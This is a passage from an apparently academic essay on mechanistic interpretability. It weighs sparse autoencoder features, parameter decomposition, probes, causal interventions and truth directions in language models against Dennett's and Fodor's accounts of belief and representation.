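Blocks help partly because they take fewer bits to specify. There are about 2^728 ways to choose 64 features from 65,536, so an efficient code needs about 728 bits to specify one choice. If the same directions come in blocks of four, we need only choose 16 blocks from 16,384, which takes about 180 bits. A block can also capture as one feature what single directions split up. In an older vision model, individual neurons and autoencoder features each responded to curves at a narrow range of angles, but Fel and colleagues found one block that covered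 every angle. In that case, one feature with several dimensions gives a shorter description than many one-dimensional features.

### What an exact copy costs

A list of active features only approximates an activation. To compare it fairly with the bit map, we also have to count the bits needed to correct its errors, as we did for bar code. The following illustration uses round numbers and makes these assumptions:

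- Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and without features the best we can do is 8 bits for each.
- For each token, 64 features are active out of a dictionary of 65,536. Each takes 16 bits to name and 8 bits for its strength.
- The features miss a fifth of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.
- The errors are Gaussian and about equally large in all 4,096 numbers, and we need them to the same precision as the original numbers.
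- The dictionary stores 4,096 numbers for each feature, at 8 bits each.

Missing a fifth is realistic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two published autoencoders for one of Google's small language models missed about 19 and 23 per cent.

The bit map takes 4,096 × 8, or 32,768 bits. The active features take 64 × 24, or 1,536 bits, which is less than 5 per cent as many. We also have to send the errors, which reduces the saving.

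Errors that vary less than the original numbers are cheaper to code. If the features miss a fraction f of the variance, each number takes fewer bits by

½ log₂ (1/f)

For a fifth, the saving is about 1.16 bits, so each error takes 6.84 bits and the 4,096 errors take about 28,000 bits in total. With the features included, the exact description takes about 29,500 bits, only 10 per cent less than the bit map.

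We also have to send the dictionary once, which takes 65,536 × 4,096 × 8 bits, or about 2.1 billion. Since the features save about 3,200 bits per token under exact coding, the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary only after about 670,000 tokens. The table shows how these figures change with the share of the variance that the features miss, with everything else held fixed.

| Variance missed | Bits for the errors | Total per token, with features | Saving | Tokens needed to pay for the dictionary |
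|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,700 | 32,300 | 2% | 4.2 million |
| 20% | 28,000 | 29,500 | 10% | 670,000 |
| 10% | 26,000 | 27,500 | 16% | 410,000 |
| 1% | 19,200 | 20,700 | 37% | 180,000 |

If the features missed more than about 59 per cent, they would cost more bits than they saved.

This research typically uses far more than 670,000 tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on 500 million tokens in its main experiments. So the features in the illustration pass Dennett's test.

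But the saving is small if the description has to be exact, as it was for bar code with 25 per cent noise, where the full description was only 16 per cent shorter than the bit map. Features, like bar code, compress their data well only if we treat what they leave out as noise.

The same calculation removes most of the saving for GPT-2. Its features missed 7 per cent of the variance, and correcting the errors takes about 3,900 bits under the same assumptions. That brings the total to about 5,300 bits, only 1 per cent less than sending the activation directly. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was slightly unfair because the autoencoder's copy was inexact.

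Whether we can ignore the remainder depends on what we use the activations for. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested them on three tasks. Classifying images and dividing them into regions hardly suffered when rounding removed a fifth of the variance, but judging depth kept 95 per cent of its accuracy only when rounding removed no more than about a tenth. An autoencoder's errors could be more harmful than these, because rounding affects all of an activation's numbers in much the same way, while an autoencoder may miss something important entirely.

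The text and the network's weights also describe the activations exactly, apart from rounding differences between computers. If the receiver already has the network, the sender need only send the text, which takes fewer than 20 bits per token. If not, sending a network with eight billion weights takes 64 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, but after about two million tokens, sending the weights and the text takes fewer bits in total than sending features and errors.

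If we wanted only the shortest exact record of a great many activations, we wouldn't use features. But that doesn't make features pointless, just as the rule for the cells didn't make the chess interpretation pointless in the Game of Life. Features also aren't dispensable by Suñé and Martínez's test, since the network takes about thirty times as many bits to state as the dictionary.

### Shorter descriptions of the weights

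The weights carry out the computation, and activations are its results. Some researchers therefore look for a short description of the weights themselves. The first of these methods, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, splits a network's weights into pieces that meet three conditions:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
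- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered across several layers. Ideally, a single piece would contain all of those weights. Removing that piece would change the network's output when the fact was relevant but not otherwise.

The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose workings they knew. In the network with the pentagon, and in a larger one with forty features in ten dimensions, the pieces matched the true directions almost perfectly but were about a tenth too small. The method also found a piece for each of the 100 functions computed by 50 neurons, though some pieces also helped compute a second function.

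This method took a lot of computation, because each piece was as large as the whole network, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used smaller pieces, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. They trained small extra networks to predict which pieces were unnecessary for each input, then checked the predictions by removing random amounts of those pieces and testing whether the output stayed the same. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones on which the first method had failed.

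In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the next version to a real, though small, language model with 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000 and needed an average of 205 for each token. A code based on the original model's predictions would take about 3.91 bits per token of ordinary text. With the pieces in place of the original weights, it would take between 3.92 and 4.36 bits, depending on how the researchers removed unneeded pieces.

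The pieces don't clearly give a shorter description of the whole network. The matrices that the researchers split up contain about 28 million numbers, and based on the sizes of those matrices, 10,000 pieces must contain between 15 and 38 million. The pieces do give a shorter description of what the network does with one token, because that takes only 205 pieces, which contain at most about 800,000 numbers.

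Bushnaq and colleagues also had to rule out splitting the network into a separate piece for each text, which gives the right output for that text alone. Only one piece would be needed at a time, but the pieces would form a giant lookup table, like Block's conversation machine, and wouldn't show how the network works. They therefore required the output to stay the same whichever combination of the unneeded pieces is present. A lookup table wouldn't meet this requirement, because the pieces for other texts would interfere.

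Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. They searched automatically for the most damaging combinations. After 20 steps of the search, the model's text still made some sense, but after 160 steps its predictions were nothing like the original's. They don't think complete resistance is desirable, since a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that would almost never matter, but they hope to do better.

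We might also want short descriptions in words. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied a language model in which most weights are zero. For 12 to 31 per cent of its weights, one short description was enough to explain what the weight was for.

A short list of weights isn't necessarily a short description of what they compute, because a few weights can interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues admit this and say nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

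### Activations or behaviour?

Dennett's argument about belief concerns what a system does, not how briefly we can describe what is inside it. Applying the argument to a language model would require compressing the model's behaviour, which is mainly the text it writes, whereas sparse autoencoders compress its activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that are faithful only to a network's outputs from those that are also faithful to its internal steps. They add that compression alone isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not usually easier to understand.

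The evidence that features compress behaviour too can look stronger than it is. It comes from tests in which a model works nearly as well after researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's approximations. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, the model's outputs scored between 0.984 and 0.993 after this replacement, on scales where 1 means no change. But Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, in which the model predicted text only as well as it had when a tenth of its training was complete.

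Even a perfect score would show only that the features preserve the model's behaviour. Someone who had only the list of 64 features and their strengths would still have to run the later layers on the approximated activation to find out what the model would write. Features compress the behaviour only if they help us predict it more simply than by running those layers.

Some features do this. If we know that the feature for Chinese is strongly active during an English conversation, we can predict that Chinese characters are likely to appear, without calculating anything else. We can therefore learn something about many words of output from one fact about the activation. We don't need to reconstruct the activation accurately to make this prediction, so the 28,000 bits of errors don't matter.

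One kind of compression can also occur without the other. Some Qwen models produce enormous activations, most often at the first token of a text, and the team removed these before training their autoencoders. A feature that captured only these activations could account for a large share of the variance without helping us predict what the model will write. Block's machine is an example of the reverse, because we can compress its replies even though it only looks them up.

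Dennett's argument therefore doesn't depend on features. A language model's behaviour could contain the patterns that we describe as beliefs even if its activations looked like random noise. His criterion also applies to the activations themselves, and a feature can be a real pattern in them without being a belief. Features support his case for belief only if knowing which ones are active helps someone better predict what the model will do.

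## Do recovered features belong to the network or to the tool that finds them?

A sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary of features, even if the network it is applied to has learned nothing. The features can pass the compression test, but a real pattern should also be projectible, add something that simpler patterns don't provide, and need only a short translation from the system's states. A feature that fails these further tests may reflect the autoencoder, or the network's input text, more than the network itself.

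### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed.

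The researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the average similarity between partners as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30 per cent were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features.

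The threshold isn't strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only a description of this feature could predict fairly reliably which texts would activate it. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to odd characters inside words. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the dictionaries were easier to describe.

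A single run misses many features, but the unmatched ones may still be real. Two birdwatchers can return from the same forest with very different lists, both accurate. But if the forest has a fixed number of species, each new list should eventually add almost nothing. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of unmatched features seemed to level off well above zero as they added seeds. Either there are far more features than these dictionaries can hold, or many features depend on where training happened to start.

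Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than those with a fixed limit on active features. Earlier studies of small autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had found that they shared over 90 per cent of their features. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more stable. Luke Marks and colleagues improved autoencoders by training two together and forcing their features to align. But the resulting agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the training forced it. Thomas Fel and colleagues designed an autoencoder for vision models that was intended to produce stable dictionaries. The problem remained in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

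### Einstein in six pieces

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell when the added features supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when they repeated information it already had, because the reconstruction then included that information twice.

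Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. These features tended to reduce the error. Many others captured the same information as features in the smaller dictionary, sometimes by combining several of them.

Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle". The larger dictionary needs only one active feature for each object instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. But if every combination is equally common, specifying an object takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, with either dictionary, and the larger one takes more bits to store. "Blue square" therefore fails the non-redundancy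 test, because "blue" and "square" together give the same information.

The researchers looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had a dictionary of 2,304 items and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model asked to choose which of five features matched a list like this was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

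The Einstein feature may not be redundant. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the pieces leave out a good deal of a typical feature. Most of the list also fits Paul Ehrlich, a famous German scientist who worked on immunity. Since the pieces occur together in texts about Einstein much more often than they would by chance, a separate feature for him may shorten the overall description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden redundancy among autoencoder features, but we have to check for it case by case.

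In some cases no amount of data would help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder can't reliably separate them by reconstructing activations unless researchers add further assumptions. Suppose a network has one direction for French grammar and another for French spelling, and every text it processes activates both or neither. The autoencoder receives only their sum. This resembles the indeterminacy Quine described, except that researchers can change one direction without the other and see what the network does.

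### Features in a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models with copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. The copies were useless at predicting text. The researchers trained autoencoders on both and asked a language model to describe 100 features from each. They then tested whether the descriptions helped the language model judge which words in a text had activated a feature.

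In many settings, especially with the larger models, the trained and random networks scored very similarly. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the test wasn't simply too easy.

The order may well come from the text. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse, and a random network still responds to the same word in a consistent way. Its layers scramble the information without destroying it, and an autoencoder can unscramble some of it. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this in small artificial examples, but they also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They left open which effect matters more.

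A feature for the word "serendipitous" in a random network would be projectible, because it would respond to the same word in new texts. So it would be real enough as a pattern in the activations, but it would tell us nothing we couldn't learn more simply by searching the text for the word.

The trained networks did differ from the random ones in deeper layers, where their features responded to a wider range of words. Features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, which is hard to explain by the rarity of any one word. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A knight's fork, an attack on two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single entry in a list of moves,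 so a network has to compute it.

### Random directions in a trained network

Another check leaves the network unchanged and deliberately weakens the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Yet three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent.

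An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations quite well from the wrong parts. The true directions would describe the data better than the ones the autoencoders found, since they leave no errors, even if Dennett might say that being used to make the data gives them no special status.

The researchers then studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. In one version of the autoencoder, they fixed the directions in the dictionary at random values and trained everything else. In another, which they called soft-frozen, each direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. Feature descriptions scored 0.88 for one type of soft-frozen autoencoder and 0.90 for the ordinary version. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.73 and the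 ordinary one scored 0.72.

These results are less damaging than they look, because a soft-frozen direction isn't really random. One that starts at right angles to the direction for "bridge" can move until its cosine with that direction is 0.6, far higher than for two random directions in a space this large. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6.

Counting bits also makes the difference clear. The table uses the earlier assumptions about how many bits an exact activation takes, and it assumes an efficient code for naming the features. One type of autoencoder used 160 of its 73,728 features for each token. The activation has 2,304 numbers, which take 18,432 bits.

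| Dictionary | Variance missed | Bits saved on errors | Bits to state the features | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 15% | 3,150 | 2,920 | 230 |
| Soft-frozen | 21% | 2,590 | 2,920 | −330 |
| Fixed random directions | 42% | 1,440 | 2,920 | −1,480 |

Only the fully trained dictionary passes, and it saves just over 1 per cent compared with the bit map. If 4 bits were enough for each feature's strength instead of 8, the soft-frozen dictionary would pass too, but the random directions would still fail. So compression distinguishes learned features from random ones better than their descriptions do. Korznikov and colleagues used their results to criticise the usual scores, but didn't conclude that autoencoders are useless.

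Another of those scores measures how well the best single feature picks out a concept, such as a positive review. Fixed random directions did as well as trained ones on this score, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck, much as a few measurements did in the dead salmon's brain.

### What a probe can read but the network doesn't use

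Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a probe instead of searching a dictionary, but the probe may compute the answer itself rather than find it in the network. A grandmaster can work out who is winning from a chess scoresheet, even though the sheet lists only moves. Similarly, a network's layers usually keep most of the information in the text, so a powerful enough probe could calculate almost anything about that text from the activations.

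In the terms of the four tests, a large probe is a long translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe several proposed remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or counting the bits needed to describe it. They say researchers never settled how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

Even a tiny probe can find something the system doesn't use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One circuit for this task has two internal switches. The first records whether the first pair matches, and the second records the final answer, which the circuit works out directly from all four objects. The output copies the second switch, so the first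 has no effect on it.

The switches agree exactly when the second pair matches, so we can always tell whether it matches by comparing them. But the circuit never makes this comparison, and we could even flip the first switch without affecting the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the part can get things wrong.

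The opposite mistake is to conclude that information is missing because a simple probe can't find it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Simple probes, which could only add up weighted activations, were poor at telling which squares held black or white pieces, but more powerful probes did well. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes could read the board when the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white.

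A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

c = m × t

The network records each piece as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. A simple probe can't recover a piece's color from this record, because it would have to multiply "mine or yours" by whose turn it is, and it can only add. It can't rely on "mine or yours" alone either, because "mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's. The network had an orderly record of the board all along, but the researchers had looked for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

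The right labels don't always make a network's representations simple. Geiger and colleagues cite a later study of small networks that learned to repeat a series of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the series as a length, and simple probes couldn't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large language model, though some features in language models do need more than one dimension.

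### Swapping the number of a noun

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change that information inside the network and see what happens. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory of such experiments, aiming to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network correctly if matching changes to the algorithm and the network have matching effects.

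The standard experiment is called an interchange intervention. Suppose we think a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by storing whether the subject is singular or plural. We can test this in six steps:

1. Write the algorithm down. It sets a variable N to singular or plural, according to the subject, and chooses the verb that agrees with N.
2. Guess where the network stores N, for example along one direction in the activation at the last word before the verb.
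3. Run the network on "The key near the cabinet". It continues with "is".
4. Run it on "The trucks near the house", and record the activation's value along the chosen direction.
5. Run the first sentence again, but put the recorded value in place of the original one and leave the rest of that activation alone.
6. Make the same change in the algorithm. N is now plural, so the algorithm predicts "are". Check whether the network agrees.

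We repeat this with many pairs of sentences. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. Some swaps should make no difference. If the second sentence is "The dog near the trees", N stays singular, so the verb should still be "is". If the network switches to "are", the chosen direction may encode the number of the nearest noun rather than that of the subject.

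In general, let i be a change to the network, ω(i) the matching change to the algorithm, and τ the translation from the network's states to the algorithm's. The algorithm fits if

τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i))

for every change we consider. Erasing information about number, as in the experiment Millière and Buckner describe, shows that a model needs it. A swap is a more demanding test because it has to produce a particular new answer.

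Often no group of neurons corresponds to a variable, so researchers look for directions in activation space that do. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the task with two pairs of objects. No set of neurons corresponded to the comparisons within each pair, but the researchers found directions that did after rotating the axes of the activation space. They trained the rotation until swaps had the effects that the algorithm predicted. The translation between network and algorithm can therefore learn part of the computation itself, as a probe can.

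### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any reversible translation, every algorithm for a task fits every network that can perform the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer could in principle lead to any of the possible outputs, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

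The proof is a more sophisticated version of the table that made a brick wall play chess. Since no two inputs produce the same activation, a translation can recover the input from the activation and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the reverse translation can produce an activation that leads to the required output. The network only has to produce different activations for different inputs and respond to the activations it receives.

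In practice researchers have to train these translations, so Sutter and colleagues tested how closely trained translations could match an algorithm to a model. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded the order of the names. With a complex enough translation, the algorithm fitted Pythia models almost perfectly, including untrained models and small trained ones that couldn't do the task.

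With simple translations, limited to rotations and reflections, the fit for a larger Pythia model improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests that the translations were picking up something the model had learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even they may have been contributing part of the solution.

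Another weakness of the complex translation was its low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in its training. It had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names, so it was projectible in a narrow sense, but it hadn't captured a general way of handling names.

Geiger and colleagues replied that a match found with an unrestricted translation still counts as a bare kind of implementation. With such a match, we could at least in principle control the network as if it ran the algorithm. But they think some implementations explain little. We usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help us predict that. In their example, a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child has a general method, it should also work for arrows that point up or down.

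They ask that the algorithm's variables correspond to parts native to how the system works, so that new inputs lead to the right values. They don't insist on simple translations in every case, since different networks may store information in different ways, but they cite evidence that locating such variables with simple translations can help predict a model's answers to unfamiliar versions of a task.

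This seems right, and it explains why simplicity matters. A short translation has little room to store answers, so if it works on new inputs, the network is probably doing most of the computation. But we still have to decide which new inputs matter. A translation that fails on unfamiliar names might be adequate for someone who will only use familiar ones.

### Can rival dictionaries all be real?

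The candidates so far do very differently on the three remaining tests.

| Candidate | Predicts new data? | Adds something? | Short translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Court citation feature, found in one run of two | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| "Blue square", if colour and shape are independent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single-word feature in a random network | Yes | No | Yes |
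| Name order, with a complex translation | Not for new names | Unclear | No |

Most dictionary features have a short translation because an autoencoder detects each one with a weighted sum and a cutoff. They are more likely to fail because they are redundant than because they lack one.

Several dictionaries can pass at once without contradicting each other. Two dictionaries describe one activation as different sums, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give one temperature different numbers. Unlike the scales, dictionaries don't convert exactly into each other, because each leaves out a different part of the activation. They conflict only if someone claims each is the complete list of the network's working parts.

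Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that we shouldn't assume there is one true list of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organs or cells depending on their purpose, without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This makes sense for dictionaries of different sizes, which may describe the same activations in more or less detail. It is less helpful for two dictionaries of the same size that differ only because of the random seed, since they aren't different levels and nobody has a purpose that favours one seed.

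We could say that a belief attribution is true only if every good interpretation includes it. The same test would exclude most features in Pythia 160M, because the dictionaries from just two runs shared only 42 per cent of their features. But the test is too strict for features. When Brown says that Ella intends to kill herself and Jones says that she doesn't, they contradict each other, whereas a dictionary can lack a feature for court citations without implying that there is no such pattern. We can check the feature directly by changing it and seeing whether the model's treatment of citations changes as predicted.

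Agreement between very different methods is better evidence that a feature belongs to the network than agreement between two autoencoders. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that linguists have identified many of the real patterns of language, which help explain both brains and language models. They point to probes and causal interventions that reveal hierarchical grammatical structure in language models that generalises across languages, though they accept that models sometimes get the structure wrong. Linguists described singular and plural long before anyone built an autoencoder, so the distinction can't be a product of an autoencoder's seed or dictionary size. If swapping singular for plural along a direction in the network changes the verb in sentences that weren't used to find that direction, we have good reason to say that the distinction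 belongs to the network.

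## Do findings inside language models dissolve the dispute with Fodor or move it?

If researchers can turn "is" into "are" by changing one direction in a network's activations, the network must use the distinction between singular and plural. Fodor's theory requires much more, including inner symbols with recurring parts and a "belief box" to hold them. Some researchers have looked for recurring parts in how language models represent sentences. Others have looked for something like the belief box, an internal difference between the sentences a model treats as true and those it treats as false.

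### Actors, chefs and professors

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained in 1988 that a network might have one feature for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved" with nothing to connect them. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered with a way to build structure from lists of numbers. Each word and each role in the sentence has its own list, and the network multiplies a word's list by the list for its role.

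Suppose John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). If we just add these, we get (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Now let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the loved one's role be (0, 1), and multiply every number for a word by every number for its role. "John loves Mary" becomes a grid with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. "Mary loves John" has the same columns in the opposite order. If f is the list for a word and r is the list for its role, the whole sentence is

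f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where ⊗ stands for this kind of multiplication. We can recover each word from the total as long as no role is a mixture of the others.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real activations have this structure. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", made from 77 occupations and five verbs, and recorded the activation at the full stop, where models tend to collect the content of a sentence. They fitted a formula of Smolensky's kind to these activations. The formula accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in three language models and more than 90 per cent in three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one list of numbers so that computers can compare meanings.

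This doesn't yet show that the parts recur. The sentences contain only 82 different words, and for most of the models the formula could use 128 or 256 numbers to describe each word. With that many numbers, it could have given "actor as subject" and "actor as object" two unrelated directions and fitted just as well.

A test in the paper's appendix is more informative. Zhang and McCoy refitted the formula after removing every sentence with a particular word in a particular role, such as "professor" as the subject, but kept sentences with "professor" as the object. They then used the formula to predict the activations for sentences with "professor" as the subject. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance for combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 97 per cent for those included. That would be hard to explain if the two uses of "professor" had nothing in common. Zhang and McCoy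 report this test for the embedding models and for small networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers, but not for the three language models.

The researchers did check whether language models use the structure. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should write "actor". They used the formula to calculate the difference between having "actor" and "linguist" as the subject, and applied that difference to the model's activations. This affected the model's answer in almost the same way as copying the activations from a real sentence about a linguist, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models.

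So the findings meet Fodor's requirement of recurring parts fairly well, and the parts have effects. But every sentence had the same form, so what looks like a representation of "subject" might only represent "second word". None of the sentences contained another sentence, as "Mary thinks that John left" does, and Fodor needed such cases to explain how people can have indefinitely many thoughts. The models' training text also probably included professors in both roles. The experiment shows that the models represent the two uses alike, which is less than systematicity requires.

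A defender of Fodor could also deny that the features summed in an activation are parts in his sense. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, but an activation contains only the sum, which we can split in endless ways. The best reply is that hardly any of those splits would let us predict the activations for an unfamiliar combination or work out how to change the model's answer.

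Finally, the models were reading English, so this is an easier test than the ones Quilty-Dunn and colleagues chose.

### Looking for a mark of truth

The belief box stands for the difference between having a thought and taking it to be true. According to Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a language model that made a similar distinction would have to tag a sentence internally as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and use the tag in working out what to write.

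Some critics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

They also explain why they would look inside a model when Dennett was content with behaviour. We can find out how confident a person is by paying them for accurate probabilities. Suppose someone states a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 80 per cent confident can expect 84 cents if they say so, but only 80 cents if they claim to be certain, so they have a reason to be honest. A language model can't collect the money, and the money may not motivate it. But researchers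 can read and alter everything inside a model, which nobody can do with a person.

In one of the first attempts to find a tag for truth, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on affirmative statements to tell true from false. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the probes failed on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe on simple affirmative statements at each layer of a model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. But on negated statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 classed almost all the true ones as false and the false ones as true. The probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

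*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an explanation by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that models represent truth with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If g and q are the two directions, an activation is roughly an average plus

t g + t n q

The product t n is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 otherwise. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but its t n is −1 because "Paris is in Japan" is false.

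A probe trained only on affirmative statements, where n is always 1, will find the direction g + q. In negated statements, truth lies along g − q. How well the probe separates true negated statements from false ones therefore depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If q is longer than g, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g, which works for both. On this account, the early layers mostly record whether Paris and Japan belong together, and later layers account for "not".

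*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models build up a representation of "not Y" and suppress the representation of Y, and that late layers then promote the answer that fits. The result looks partly like the direction for "not" added to the direction for Y, but the study concludes that addition can't be the whole explanation. One reason is that adding the same vector to every negated statement moves the true and false ones equally, so it can't swap them. The product t n does swap them, and Smolensky's scheme also relies on multiplication.

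*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also compares fourteen small language models. It finds a separate axis for truth in each category of fact, and the axes are arranged similarly in all 91 pairs of models. Agreement averages about 0.8 after correction for measurement error. The arrangement is absent from the models' input layer, so it seems to come from what the networks compute. This is better evidence than two autoencoders finding the same feature in one network, although models that learned from similar text may also share that text's peculiarities.

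### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree, and they think that the better a representation meets the conditions overall, the more useful it is to regard it as belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is usually right about things we would expect the model to know | Good for simple facts |
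| Coherence | Tags fit together, so that a statement and its negation get opposite ones | Poor in early layers, better in middle ones |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across different subjects | Mixed, since some directions carry over to new subjects but categories of fact also have their own axes |
| Use | The model relies on the tag when it decides what to write | Shown in some experiments, but some models' answers don't follow the tag |

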